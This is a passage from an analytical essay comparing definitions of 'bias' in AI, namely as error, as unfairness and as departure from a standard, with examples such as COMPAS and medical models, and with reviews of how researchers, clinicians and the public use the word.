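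Her main example, COMPAS, supports her argument better. Judges in several US jurisdictions use its scores, which estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly classified Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest regardless of race. These two standards conflict when rearrest rates differ between groups, just as the medical fairness metrics do when disease rates differ. Arriagada-Bruneau concludes that the two sides disagreed about which idea of fairness should govern decisions about people's liberty, and that better engineering couldn't have settled the disagreement.

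She adds that COMPAS predicts rearrest, not crime. Rearrest depends partly on where the police patrol, so where policing is racially unequal, a more accurate model is better at predicting whom the police will watch. The scores can also affect what they predict. If a judge detains someone because of a high score, that person may lose a job or a home and so get a higher score next time.

Arriagada-Bruneau therefore wants organisations to manage bias over time instead of trying to remove it before release. Organisations would study how institutions produced the data before building a model, and give a review body the authority to decide, not just advise. After release, they would monitor the system's effects on different groups and withdraw it if it kept making inequity worse.

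She criticises normative definitions of bias as well as technical ones. In her view, "bias" typically means a departure from accuracy or neutrality, while "unfairness" means an unjust disadvantage, often one that institutions cause. She cites Whittlestone and colleagues, who complain that some authors simply define bias as unfair discrimination, as Friedman and Nissenbaum did for the word's moral sense. She worries that if the two words mean the same thing, developers who reduce a statistical measure of bias will claim to have made the system fair.

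Developers do make that claim, but it doesn't follow from Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition, because a statistical measure can't establish that a system's grounds are reasonable. Arriagada-Bruneau also doesn't fully separate the two concepts. Early on, she describes bias as commonly involving disadvantageous outcomes, and she ends by calling it "a condition to be governed" that nobody can eliminate. If bias includes so much of a system's social setting, it is hard to tell whether it has decreased. Her practical advice doesn't depend on which definition is used, since a hospital could monitor and withdraw a model under any of them.

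*The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) reports Hampton's criticism that the word "bias" hides oppressive institutions and makes a model's unfairness look purely accidental. Hampton prefers "algorithmic oppression". *Conservative AI and social inequality* cites Hoffmann's related point that talk of bias concentrates on disadvantage and neglects the conditions that give other people advantages.

### Why put unfairness in the definition

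In 2020, the UK cancelled its university entrance exams because of COVID-19 and used an algorithm to assign grades. Students at state schools tended to get lower grades than their teachers had given them, while those at private schools were more likely to see their grades rise. Days of protest against class discrimination followed. Because nobody had sat the exams, there were no true grades to measure the algorithm's errors against. An analyst could have measured the gap between state and private schools, but this wouldn't have shown whether state school teachers had been too generous or the algorithm too harsh. Defining bias as unfair disadvantage directly captures the protesters' complaint that students were losing out because of class.

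Defining bias as unfair disadvantage also distinguishes the Toronto classrooms from the exam hall. Under an error definition, neither case is biased, because alphabetical order put everyone in the right place. Under a difference definition, the result depends on what the analyst measures. Room assignments differ by race in both cases, while start dates differ only in Toronto. Start dates are the obvious measure, but only because two weeks of school matter to a child and the choice of exam room doesn't.

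Defining bias as unfairness also explains why bias matters. Under Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition, a finding of bias gives a hospital a reason to act, because it includes the judgment that the system is unfair. Fletcher and colleagues, in *Addressing Fairness, Bias, and Appropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, would first identify bias and then judge whether it is unfair, so a finding of bias doesn't yet give the hospital that reason. Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition can also apply when a model's predictions are correct. The algorithm that correctly predicted longer hospital stays for patients from poorer areas could count as biased if a hospital used its predictions to deny those patients help with going home.

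### Disagreement about what is fair

Defining bias as unfairness requires a view of what is fair, and people's views differ. Suppose an algorithm puts smokers lower on the waiting list for heart rehabilitation, in an area where most smokers are poor. Someone who thinks everyone should have equal access would call it biased. Someone who accepts inequalities that result from free choices might not, if smoking was a free choice. Followers of John Rawls would probably object because it puts an underprivileged group further behind.

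Ordinary people also disagree about what is fair. Kordzadeh and Ghasemaghaei describe a study of how to distribute donated food, in which some people thought the cheapest method was the fairest, others wanted to go by need or merit, and others wanted equal shares. They add that people may judge the same outcome fair or unfair depending on how an algorithm reached it. Panch and colleagues concede that evaluating fairness is "ultimately qualitative" and open to the evaluators' biases.

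A defender of the unfairness definition can reply that people often agree about a case without agreeing on a theory. The Toronto delays were unfair on all three views about the smokers, because the children got unequal schooling, none of them had chosen their surnames, and the delay didn't help anyone underprivileged. The other definitions also require value judgements, since somebody has to decide which errors to measure or which groups to compare. An unfairness definition at least makes the judgement explicit, so that others can challenge the reason given for a gap.

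This reply works for clear cases but doesn't help with the smokers. Two hospitals could have the same algorithm and the same figures, yet only one might report bias. Panch and colleagues want the public sector to set standards of fairness, which would make reports more consistent but wouldn't end the disagreement. The objection is a good reason to ask researchers to state their view of fairness when they report bias, but a weaker reason to remove unfairness from the definition.

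### Whether the definition is circular

If "biased" already means "unfair", saying a model is unfair because it is biased explains nothing. Philosophers have a similar debate about discrimination. An earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether discrimination is wrong by definition or whether calling it wrong is a further moral judgement.

Willemsen, Degn and colleagues (2024), in *Wrongful discrimination*, studied how people use the word "discriminatory". They asked 1,019 English speakers to rate how contradictory certain statements were, from 1 (definitely not a contradiction) to 9 (definitely one). Calling a company's policy "discriminatory" but not morally wrong scored 6.02 on average. The average scores were below 4.6 when the word was "selective", "preferential" or "differential", though many participants had trouble understanding "differential". Calling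 someone's behaviour discriminatory but not morally wrong scored only 5.05, which was not significantly above the midpoint. They conclude that people no longer use "discriminatory" descriptively, which seems a little strong given the result for behaviour.

They also found that "unjust discrimination" became common from the 1860s and declined from the 1930s, and they attribute the decline to the noun itself taking on the negative judgement. "Discriminatory" still describes what someone did as well as judging it, and philosophers call a concept that does both "thick". The study didn't cover "bias", which statisticians still use without moral judgement, but in its moral sense it could be thick too. Under Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition, a biased system repeatedly denies some people a good on unreasonable grounds, so a hospital that overcharges every patient may be unfair but isn't biased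 in this sense.

Traag and Waltman define bias more specifically, as a direct causal effect that people consider unjustified. In their hypothetical example, gender directly affects researchers' productivity, which people consider unjustified, and productivity affects who gets a faculty position, which people consider justified. The example therefore has a gender bias in productivity but only a gender disparity in faculty positions. Both outcomes are unfair on their account, so "biased" and "unfair" can't mean the same thing. The distinction also helps in choosing a remedy, because it suggests changing the conditions that make women less productive rather than correcting prejudice in the hiring committee, which would achieve little.

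The circularity objection is right that calling a system "biased" can't explain why it is unfair. Critics of the Toronto school boards had to give a separate reason, that children had lost two weeks of school because of their surnames.

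## Bias as any departure from a standard

A neutral definition counts any departure from a standard as a bias, whether the departure is good, bad or harmless. Its supporters want a single definition that fits everything people call biased, from coins to judges to chest X-ray models. The philosopher Louise Antony (2022) gives the example of a coin bent so that it lands on one face more often. The coin is biased, but nothing is inherently wrong with it. A stronger argument for neutrality is that a machine learning system with no bias at all couldn't learn anything useful.

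### Why a model can't learn without bias

In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell used "bias" to mean any reason, other than fit with the training data, to prefer one generalisation over another. Researchers now call this inductive bias.

Suppose a developer wants a model that diagnoses flu from three yes-or-no features: fever, cough and aching muscles. There are eight possible combinations of symptoms. A rule labels each combination "flu" or "no flu", so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. The training data cover six of the combinations, and in those six everyone with a fever had flu and nobody else did. That leaves 2², or four, rules, which differ only on the two combinations missing from the data:

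| Rule | Fever and cough, no aches | Cough and aches, no fever |
|---|---|---|
| A | Flu | Flu |
| B | Flu | No flu |
| C | No flu | Flu |
| D | No flu | No flu |

All four rules fit the data perfectly. For each new kind of patient, two rules give "flu" and two give "no flu", so a vote among them would tie. More patients with the same six combinations wouldn't break the tie. A developer who prefers simple rules would choose Rule B, which amounts to "flu if there is a fever". One who thinks a missed case is worse than a false alarm would choose Rule A. Mitchell's list of useful biases includes a preference for simplicity, factual knowledge of the subject and the intended use of the result.

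This argument shows that a model needs some inductive bias, but not that any particular bias is good. If Rule B is correct, a model that follows Rule C will get every new patient wrong. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, point out that some such rule always fits the data, and that following it is arguably no better than making no predictions. The amount of bias matters too. Hellström and colleagues explain that developers limit the search to a set of functions, such as straight lines. The model may fit the noise in its training data if the set is too large, and it fits old and new cases equally badly if the set is too small.

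Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, applies the same idea to people. A shaded circle on a page could be a bump, a dent or a flat drawing, and the human visual system resolves the ambiguity by assuming that light comes from above. The assumption usually works because sunlight does come from above, though a deep-sea creature lit from below would need the opposite one. Johnson thinks social biases have the same function. In one of her examples, an admissions program called MatGPT learns from records of successful mathematicians, most of them men, and rejects an applicant called Mary because she doesn't resemble them. Like the visual system, the program uses a past regularity to settle a question that its evidence leaves open. Johnson therefore calls both biased, and accepts that a further theory is needed to explain why only the program's bias is objectionable.

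### Statistical, moral and legal standards

*Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) defines bias as "deviation from a standard". The standard may be statistical, moral, legal or of some other kind, so a system can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. For example, a self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh may match how people drive in Pittsburgh but not how they drive elsewhere in the United States.

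Danks and London also compare two professions. By their figures, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists, so both professions had a statistical bias relative to the population. Whether either had a moral bias depends on what the right proportion would be and how the actual one came about. They suggest that the shortage of women in engineering is more suspicious because there is a history of workplace discrimination against women but not against men.

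When standards conflict, meeting one can require departing from another. Suppose patients from poor districts account for 30% of a city's need for physiotherapy but have received only 10% of the appointments. An algorithm trained on the hospital's records would learn to continue this pattern. Danks and London think developers in such a case might deliberately train the algorithm on data that reflect the desired distribution, with 30% of appointments going to these patients. The training data would be biased by a statistical standard so that the algorithm could be unbiased by a moral one.

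A similar conflict arises when the law forbids the use of a feature that helps predict the outcome, because leaving it out to meet the legal standard makes the predictions less accurate. Danks and London argue that the word "unbiased" is unclear in such cases, because no available system meets every standard. They consider a bare accusation of bias uninformative, since it doesn't specify the standard, the size of the deviation or whether the deviation is objectionable. This is a good objection to the many definitions that don't state a standard.

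### Crimes, referees and symmetry

Waters and Honenberger object that this definition is too broad. Every crime deviates from a legal standard, so every crime would be a bias. An athlete who failed a tryout would have given a biased performance, even if 98% of the others failed too.

If the departure had to be systematic, a single theft would not count as bias, but a burglar's repeated thefts still would. The philosopher Thomas Kelly faces a similar problem in *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), where he describes bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. As he acknowledges, someone who always makes the same mistake in long division fits this description without seeming biased. A reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* gives the example of a basketball referee who always penalises the wrong player in one kind of collision, but does so equally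 often for both teams. The reviewer argues that this referee is incompetent but not biased.

Kelly replies that he is trying to capture what is theoretically important about bias, not to define every use of the word. He also observes that typical biases violate a symmetry, which is a requirement to treat like cases alike in some relevant respect. A college violates a symmetry if it gives two equally qualified applicants different chances because of their race, and so does a coin that favours heads. A police officer who stops only Black drivers for speeding is biased for the same reason. Breaking the law against burglary isn't a bias, because that law doesn't require treating like cases alike. The referee treats both teams alike and so isn't biased by this test.

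Waters and Honenberger adopt this part of Kelly's account and define bias as "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard". Their definition is more neutral than his. Kelly separates a pejorative sense of "bias", in which it is always bad, from a non-pejorative one, as in a biased coin. Even so, as Kishore (2024) notes in another review, Kelly accepts that morality can require someone to be biased, because complying with one norm sometimes means departing from another.

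Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, is suspicious of the idea that "bias" has a non-pejorative sense. Kelly replies in *In Defense of Bias* (2025) that people can use the word correctly without evaluating anything. He seems right, since an engineer who applies a bias voltage to a transistor isn't misusing the word. Kelly also argues, against Johnson, that many typical biases don't involve settling a question that the evidence leaves open. An evaluator who ignores Mary's excellent grades in mathematics might be an example, because the grades are already good evidence of her ability.

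### When an asymmetry is acceptable

The world is full of asymmetries, so a completely symmetrical model would describe it badly. Waters and Honenberger conclude that developers should ask which asymmetries are unacceptable, and they give three possible reasons for rejecting one. It may make a system less accurate, treat people unfairly, or depart from a valid ideal of reasoning, such as the rules of probability. In a 2024 preprint of the paper, errors, unequal treatment and departures from an ideal process were the three main classes of bias. The published version keeps the three headings as reasons for finding a bias unacceptable, but still leaves the verdict to the context:

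| Departure from | Acceptable example | Unacceptable example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A model with more systematic error but less error overall | Ecological data that an unreliable field worker inflated |
| Equal treatment | Giving more medical resources to patients at higher risk | Wrongly predicting reoffending more often for Black defendants than for white ones |
| An ideal process | A mental shortcut that speeds up decisions in an emergency | Nurses trusting diagnostic equipment more than the evidence warrants |

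Since fairness metrics conflict, almost every model treats groups unequally by at least one of them. Waters and Honenberger advise choosing a metric that suits the model's use. Equal shares may suit emergency payments to all citizens, while equal error rates may be better for deciding who needs suicide prevention support, because mistakes there are especially harmful. They also say that an unfair inequality may be acceptable if even the worst-off people benefit and no fairer system is feasible. A hospital could use this argument to defend a model that finds more disease in rich and poor patients alike but helps the rich most.

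Their definition does not clearly fit some of their own examples. They describe a hospital dataset with more prostate cancer among men than women as an acceptable bias that needs no action. But nobody expects men and women to have equal rates of prostate cancer, so it is hard to see which "contextually relevant" symmetry the data violate. They also write that any asymmetry can be described as a bias of some kind, which would make a record of which patients have diabetes biased simply because some do and others don't.

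A symmetry definition also seems unable to cover statistical bias without counting crimes as biases. Waters and Honenberger count an inaccurate model as asymmetrical by treating its answers and reality as two sides that ought to match. They treat a system's actual and ideal reasoning in the same way. But a burglar's conduct and the law also ought to match, so crimes would be biases and the definition would be no narrower than Danks and London's. Waters and Honenberger could avoid this by insisting that symmetry means treating like cases alike. A bathroom scale that reads a kilogram heavy for everyone would then be unbiased, so the definition would no longer cover the statistical sense of the word.

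### Desirable bias in medicine

Some medical researchers call certain biases desirable. Their example, cited by Arias-Duart and colleagues, is a model that predicts heart disease better when it includes patients' sex. Suppose that, among patients whose records are otherwise identical, 5% of women and 11% of men develop heart disease. If there are equal numbers of each, a model that ignores sex will estimate everyone's risk at 8%. Doctors who treat patients with a risk of 10% or more will treat none of them. A model that includes sex will estimate the women's risk at 5% and the men's at 11%, so the doctors will treat the men.

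Under a neutral definition, both models are biased. The first departs from the actual risks of women and men, and the second departs from the standard of giving the same score to patients who differ only in sex. Only the second bias is desirable. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski would call only the first model biased, because they count only systematic errors as bias. People using either definition could recommend the second model, so the choice of definition here affects only what they call it.

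The choice could matter more if the figures were wrong. If doctors had overlooked heart disease in women, the true rate might be 10% instead of 5%, and the model that includes sex would leave those women untreated. A developer who had classed the model's use of sex as a desirable bias might not look for this mistake. Waters and Honenberger recommend keeping a bias that reflects a real difference while preventing it from having unfair effects on decisions. This requires checking the treatments people receive as well as the predictions.

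### The cost of a neutral word

A patient who hears that a hospital's model is biased will probably want to know whether it is safe for her. If "bias" is a neutral term, she can't tell, because the model might often miss her disease or might correctly give men a higher risk of prostate cancer. A developer has the same problem with an audit that finds bias in every model. If "bias" means error or unfairness, finding it is at least a reason to investigate.

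Waters and Honenberger recognise the danger that people will ignore warnings about harmful biases on the grounds that bias is "inevitable and often good". They propose that anyone who calls a system biased should specify which symmetry it violates, whether the violation is desirable, and why. Danks and London similarly ask for a concrete standard.

These requirements would make claims of bias much clearer if people followed them. But most of the papers that Ghosh and Wilson reviewed gave no working definition of bias, and authors who don't define the word seem unlikely to add two or three explanations to every claim. Where authors do add them, they no longer need the word. A report could state that a model misses more heart attacks in women than in men and that the resulting delay in women's treatment is unfair. A neutral definition is useful for comparing what statisticians, psychologists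 and ethicists mean by "bias", but it makes the word poorly suited to warning readers about a problem.

### Positionality in place of bias

Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, agree that bias is a deviation from a standard, and for that reason they think bias is the wrong concept for much of what large language models do. A law or a benchmark can provide the standard when a system makes decisions about people, but when someone asks a chatbot for a story or advice, there may be no decision to audit and no correct output to compare with. They quote other researchers who liken the problem to asking whether *Anna Karenina* is a better novel than *Jane Eyre*. They accept that researchers can measure bias in narrower tasks, such as inserting pronouns into template documents.

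Murray-Rust and colleagues propose "positionality" in place of bias, a term with roots in feminist theories of knowledge. A researcher's positionality is the social position from which she studies something, and some researchers publish statements describing theirs. Murray-Rust and colleagues argue that a language model's text also comes from a position, though they don't claim that models are people. The training text forms the first layer of that position, and later tuning, the developer's standing instructions, the application and the conversation itself add others. They also distinguish between the positions of a model's makers, the behaviour the makers intend and the behaviour the model shows. People can then ask how a model came to answer as it did, and challenge those responsible, without assuming that an unbiased version is possible.

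This helps with some medical advice. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether to accept a treatment that would give her a few more months of life but make her very ill. One answer might emphasise survival and another comfort, and both could be medically accurate. There is no agreed standard for choosing between them, but she would still benefit from knowing whose values shaped the answer. If the chatbot regularly gives the wrong dose of a drug, though, it is departing from a standard, and it makes sense to call the error a bias. Chest X-ray models are closer to the dose example, so the argument for positionality doesn't show that papers about them should stop using the word "bias".

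Waters and Honenberger try to fit the same phenomenon into their own definition. They say a model trained mainly on English-language sources may have a "worldview bias" towards individualist and pro-Western views. On their account, the asymmetry is between this model and either other models or the average of all possible models. Nobody could calculate that average, and it is unclear why a model ought to match it. The example therefore supports Murray-Rust and colleagues' claim that open-ended text often has no suitable standard.

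### A map of moral commitments

Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, proposes another replacement. Neuman objects that people use "bias" for statistical errors, stereotypes, performance gaps and political disagreements, which have no single cause or remedy. A judgement of bias also presupposes a baseline, which could be equal treatment, need, merit or repair for past injustice. Neuman would therefore map a model's moral commitments by asking questions such as these:

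- Whose welfare does the model give weight to?
- Does it distinguish disadvantage from personal responsibility?
- Does it favour equal outcomes, or a sufficient minimum for everyone?
- Do its judgements stay the same when someone swaps the demographic labels but leaves people's material circumstances unchanged?

The algorithm discussed earlier puts smokers lower on the waiting list for heart rehabilitation. People who disagree about whether it is biased could still agree with a map that describes the ranking as based on holding smokers responsible for their illness. The map would show them what they were arguing about, but it wouldn't settle whether the hospital should use the algorithm.

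Neuman also argues that a model that disadvantages a racial group is objectionable because people are entitled to things such as equal standing, fair opportunity or repair for earlier exclusion, not because the model is asymmetric. This explains racial bias better than asymmetry does. But Neuman goes too far in claiming that every allegation of bias ultimately invokes some conception of justice. A nurse can report that a blood pressure monitor reads three points too high without relying on any conception of justice.

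Neuman suggests that a language model might offer a "view from everywhere", because it represents many social identities without having any of them. Neuman compares this to John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing who they will be. Murray-Rust and colleagues reply that a model's text always comes from somewhere in particular. Neuman partly concedes this, writing that a model that consistently appeals to rights and tolerance may reflect cosmopolitan liberalism or the professional norms of technology institutions. Calling such a model unbiased would treat one historical morality as the neutral baseline.

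A hospital that used Neuman's map would still have to measure errors, because the map might show that a triage model prioritises the sickest patients even when the model often fails to identify them.

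## How researchers, health professionals and the public use the word

Most people who write or talk about bias in AI never define it, so others have to infer their meaning from what they measure or complain about. Researchers have tried to do this systematically by reviewing papers, interviewing people who work with healthcare AI and surveying the public.

### Motives and measurements in language technology

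In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They searched the field's main archive for "bias" or "fairness", followed citations to and from the papers they found, and checked conferences in neighbouring fields. They kept only papers about social bias in written text, which excluded work on inductive bias, for example.

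For each paper, they recorded why the authors were concerned about bias and what the authors measured or tried to fix. They sorted both mainly by type of harm. A system causes allocational harm when it distributes things such as jobs or credit unfairly between groups. It causes representational harm when it demeans a group, portrays it less favorably than others or ignores it.

| Concern | Papers giving it as a motive | Papers measuring or reducing it |
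|---|---|---|
| Allocational harm | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harm | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations with a group's language | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |

A paper can count in several rows, and 20 surveys and frameworks had a category of their own.

The largest mismatch is in allocational harm, and it is common in work on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that NLP systems use to represent words. Researchers may worry that sexist embeddings will lead hiring software to reject women, then measure only how closely the embeddings associate women with certain occupations. They may well have found a stereotype, but they haven't shown that any applicant lost a job because of it.

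Researchers also use the same phrase for quite different findings. Blodgett and colleagues give three examples that all went by the name of "racial bias":

- Embeddings placed names associated with African Americans closer to unpleasant words than names associated with European Americans.
- Programs that score the emotion in a text gave different scores to sentences depending on which of these names they contained.
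- Programs that detect abusive language rated tweets with features of African-American English as more offensive.

The first two findings are about how a system handles mentions of people, while the third is about how it treats the people who wrote the tweets. Fixing one of these problems might not fix the others.

According to the review, 16% of the papers gave only vague reasons for studying bias or none at all, and 32% showed no apparent normative concern. The lack of normative concern is a failing only if one accepts the reviewers' premise that analysing bias is "an inherently normative process". One of their examples is a translation study by Saunders and Byrne, who were concerned that an excess of some gendered forms in the training data led to identifiable errors. If bias is defined as error, that is reason enough to call the data biased. Vague or missing reasons are harder to defend,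 because readers need to know what is wrong with a system whichever definition they prefer.

### What counts as having no definition

Ghosh and Wilson looked for definitions rather than motives in 189 papers from the Association for Computational Linguistics, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the machine learning conference NeurIPS and the fairness conference FAccT. They screened 727 abstracts by hand and removed papers on biases unrelated to human identity or opinion, such as a model's tendency to choose whichever answer comes first. For NeurIPS and AAAI, they considered only the first 250 of more than 3,000 Google Scholar results each, so Google's ranking partly determined which papers they read.

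| What the paper offers | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit definition in words | 34 | 18% |
| Examples of bias | 61 | 32% |
| Only a mathematical definition or measure | 94 | 50% |

Their figure of 155 papers (82%) with no working definition combines the last two rows. But someone who accepts a difference definition could say that many of the 94 papers did define bias. One of them defines gender bias in image search results as the difference between the numbers of images of each gender, divided by a normalising factor. Another team could calculate this exactly, but the formula doesn't explain why equal numbers are the right standard, which is what Ghosh and Wilson want to know. If a formula counts as a definition, the share of papers without one falls from 82% to 32%.

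The count of 34 explicit definitions may be too high. One of the examples that Ghosh and Wilson call clear comes from Chen and colleagues, who divide the biases of people and models that judge texts into those related to a text's meaning and those unrelated to it. This is a classification, and it explains both kinds using the word "bias" itself.

"Bias" in these papers usually meant gender bias. Of the 189 papers, 151 (80%) studied gender, and 58 studied nothing else. Race or ethnicity was next with 57 papers (30%), followed by age with 39 (21%), religion with 36 (19%) and nationality with 25 (13%). Of the 151 papers on gender, 138 treated it as having only two categories, and 114 of those acknowledged this as a limitation. The reason given was often that the available datasets had labels only for men and women.

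Ghosh and Wilson want researchers to stop assuming that bias is always bad. They compare having a bias to having an opinion and treat harm as a separate matter. In their example, a model that offers flu vaccines to older adults before younger ones has an age bias, but a useful one, because older adults are at higher risk. Blodgett and colleagues, by contrast, treat the word as a judgement that something is harmful. In their reviews, both groups criticise other researchers for not defining bias.

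The 2020 review ended with a request that authors explain which system behaviours are harmful, how, to whom and why. By 2025 it had more than 1,400 citations, but Ghosh and Wilson found only three papers in their collection that cited this advice when defining bias. Others may have followed the advice without citing it. The two reviews can't show whether practice improved in between, because one recorded motives and the other definitions, and they drew on different venues.

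### A topic model of 6,520 abstracts

*Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues, 2026) covered far more papers by using a topic model, a program that sorts documents by vocabulary. If "patient", "clinical" and "risk" keep appearing in the same abstracts, the program groups them into a topic. It then estimates how much of each abstract belongs to each topic.

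Researchers searched for papers since 2000 with "bias" in the title, abstract or keywords, and narrowed the results to 6,520 by adding AI terms such as "deep learning" and "clustering". A program found 39 topics in these papers. The researchers discarded 15 topics that changed when they ran the program again and six that were incoherent or irrelevant. Coders then read the 20 most typical papers for each of the remaining 18 topics to see how their authors understood bias.

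Jarrahi and colleagues derived two broad conceptions of bias from these topics. In the technical conception, bias is a persistent departure from accuracy, much as in an error definition. In the sociotechnical conception, it is a departure from equal or fair outcomes for social groups, and it arises from how technology and society interact.

It would be natural to read this as a count of how many researchers hold each view, but the method can't provide one. The search matched a word, and many of the matches concern something else:

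- One topic consists of papers on the bias field, the uneven brightness that corrupts MRI scans.
- Another is about choosing the weights and bias terms of neural networks, where a bias is just an adjustable number.
- A third includes "center bias", people's tendency to look at the middle of a picture, which developers build into models that predict where people will look.

"Bias" has several unrelated meanings in AI research. An engineer who corrects "bias" in a brain scan by evening out its brightness isn't expressing an opinion about discrimination, and may well think that discriminatory software is unjust. Jarrahi and colleagues present the adjustable number called a "bias" in neural networks as evidence of "divergent conceptions" of bias in the research community, but it is better evidence that the word has separate meanings.

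Jarrahi and colleagues' division of the topics is also doubtful in places. They describe papers on data bias as leaning towards the sociotechnical conception, but two of the four topics in that group seem purely technical. One is a shift in values that slows the training of image networks, and the other is search algorithms that deliberately favour promising solutions. They themselves observe that researchers on both topics often pay little attention to how people will use the results. They also concede that some topics may not centre on bias, and recommend a further review of papers that are only about bias.

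They present the size of their collection as an advantage over Kordzadeh and Ghasemaghaei's review. But their search admitted almost any AI paper containing the word "bias", which made disagreement between definitions more likely, just as that review's narrow screening made agreement more likely.

In the topic on medical applications, "bias" typically meant factors that distort a study's conclusions, the sense used in PROBAST+AI, the tool for judging studies of prediction models. A doctor who wants papers about unequal care and searches for bias in medical AI may therefore find many about flawed studies instead. This conclusion is tentative because Jarrahi and colleagues didn't search the medical database PubMed directly.

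### Three views among people who work with healthcare AI

The 72 people whom Aquino and colleagues interviewed included 22 clinicians, 17 regulatory experts, 10 developers, 8 researchers and 7 entrepreneurs. The others were managers of screening programmes and representatives of patients. Each interview lasted between 20 and 90 minutes and covered many issues besides bias. Aquino and colleagues sorted what people said about bias into three views:

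- The bias-critical view is that bias is a real problem that can endanger patients or make health inequity worse. Most interviewees held this view, and they were mainly clinicians and regulators.
- The bias-apologist view is that AI has biases but raises no greater ethical concern than existing practice. A small group drawn from all roles held it. A screening manager pointed out that an algorithm's biases can at least be measured.
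- The bias-denial view is that bias doesn't affect medical AI, or doesn't affect it in Australia, where the research team was based. Another small group held it, including developers, entrepreneurs and screening managers, but no regulatory or legal experts.

A clinician in the group that denied bias said that "a rib fracture is a rib fracture". A developer similarly argued that imaging data is neither good nor bad, because an image is just what the machine produces. Another developer, who worked with tissue samples and never knew what the patients looked like, supposed that people's organs were much the same whatever their race.

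Even if they are right that a broken rib looks the same in everyone, a model could miss more fractures in one group of patients if their scans came from worse machines or had less accurate labels. Aquino and colleagues similarly write that members of racial minorities in the United States disproportionately attend hospitals that have poorer imaging equipment and rely on generalists with little experience of interpreting scans. A model trained on those hospitals' records inherits the problem. The claim that scans carry no trace of race is also doubtful, since Yang and colleagues could often identify Black patients from a model's internal representation of chest X-rays.

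Aquino and colleagues conclude that people who deny bias are factually wrong. This conclusion is right if the denial means that medical AI works equally well for everyone. But the clinician may have meant only that a scanner treats all bodies alike, which could be true even of a system that misses more disease in some groups. Aquino and colleagues tried to clarify the term during the interviews but acknowledge that people still interpreted it differently depending on their expertise, so some of the disagreement about whether bias exists may have been about what the word means.

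A similar problem affects the bias-apologist view. Aquino and colleagues define algorithmic bias as systematic errors that unfairly advantage or disadvantage people. Under that definition, calling a bias acceptable sounds almost contradictory. But it is consistent if "bias" means a measurable error, as it apparently did for the screening manager, who could accept a small, known error in return for earlier diagnoses without defending anything unfair.

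Two other interviewees used the word in nearly opposite ways. A developer considered a model biased if it relied on ethnicity, saying that giving ethnicity much weight would make an algorithm "biased towards or away from these groups". A clinician said that a model could be biased because it left out information it needed to be accurate, such as race, employment and housing. They would give conflicting advice on how to make a model less biased, even though both wanted to treat patients well.

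Aquino and colleagues' interviews are good evidence of how people reason about bias, but not of how common each view is. They recruited people through Twitter, newsletters and direct invitations, and didn't ask everyone the same questions. They also didn't record interviewees' gender or race, so they couldn't check whether people from groups that AI tends to serve badly were more likely to be critical.

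### A survey of the public in five African countries

*Nteasee* (Asiedu, Kauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a November 2023 survey of 672 people in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa about AI in healthcare, along with interviews with 50 experts. Google funded the study and employed its authors.

Respondents to the survey said whether they agreed with the definitions it gave for four terms. For "bias", 81% agreed, 13% were neutral and 7% disagreed. Agreement was lowest for "bias" and highest for "AI", at 96%.

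It is hard to know what the doubters objected to, because the definition of bias had several parts. It began with results that may be harmful because of mistaken assumptions or other elements in the development of an AI system. For healthcare, it added different treatment or outcomes for different people due to unequal care, limited data and differences in access. Someone could accept one part and reject the other.

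Agreement is also weak evidence of what people understood by the word beforehand, since they had just read the definition. Asiedu and colleagues asked them to define bias in their own words. Those answers would be better evidence, but the paper presents them only in a figure.

The next question was whether an AI tool would be "biased towards or against you", explained as treating the person better or worse than others. This definition doesn't require harm or a mistake, so a respondent who had just agreed that bias means harmful results now had to use the word for better treatment too.

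Most respondents didn't expect a health tool to perform differently for them than for other people, whereas most of the experts thought differences between groups were likely. One expert, a public health researcher in Nigeria, defined bias as occurring when people build an algorithm from incomplete or misrepresentative data, without regard to context, and it then produces harmful results. The researcher objected to talking about algorithms as if they had minds of their own and nobody was responsible for them.

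All respondents had completed secondary school, could read complex English and had already heard of AI. The survey therefore can't show what "bias" means to people with less schooling or to those who would discuss it in Twi, Hausa or Zulu.

### Whether missing definitions change results

None of these studies tested whether leaving out a definition changes what researchers find. Someone could test this by giving several teams the same model and data, giving only some of them a definition of bias, and comparing their conclusions. Ghosh and Wilson could have made a weaker comparison within their 189 papers by checking, for example, whether papers with definitions explained more often how to apply their findings to real AI systems. Only 20 papers explained this, and Ghosh and Wilson report no such comparison.

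How a team defines bias could affect which gap between groups it decides to measure, though adding a definition won't change the size of a gap already measured. The best evidence for this effect is that 30 NLP papers gave allocational harm as a motive and only four measured or tried to reduce it. But careful definitions might not have changed this, because following what happens to real job applicants is much harder than analysing a set of embeddings.

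A study by Sap and colleagues, which Blodgett and colleagues describe, comes closer to an experiment. People who labelled tweets for offensiveness were significantly less likely to call tweets with features of African-American English offensive if the researchers had first told them about possible dialect differences. Since developers train and test models on such labels, the instructions could change a model's measured performance. However, the instructions concerned dialect and offensive language, so the study doesn't show that defining "bias" would have a similar effect.

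There is much better evidence that missing definitions make papers hard to compare. Blodgett and colleagues found that many of the techniques in the 146 papers they reviewed were "not comparable to one another". A reviewer measuring racial bias in language systems would need to combine distances between words, emotion scores and ratings of offensive tweets, and their average would be meaningless.

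## Disagreement over where bias comes from and whom it affects
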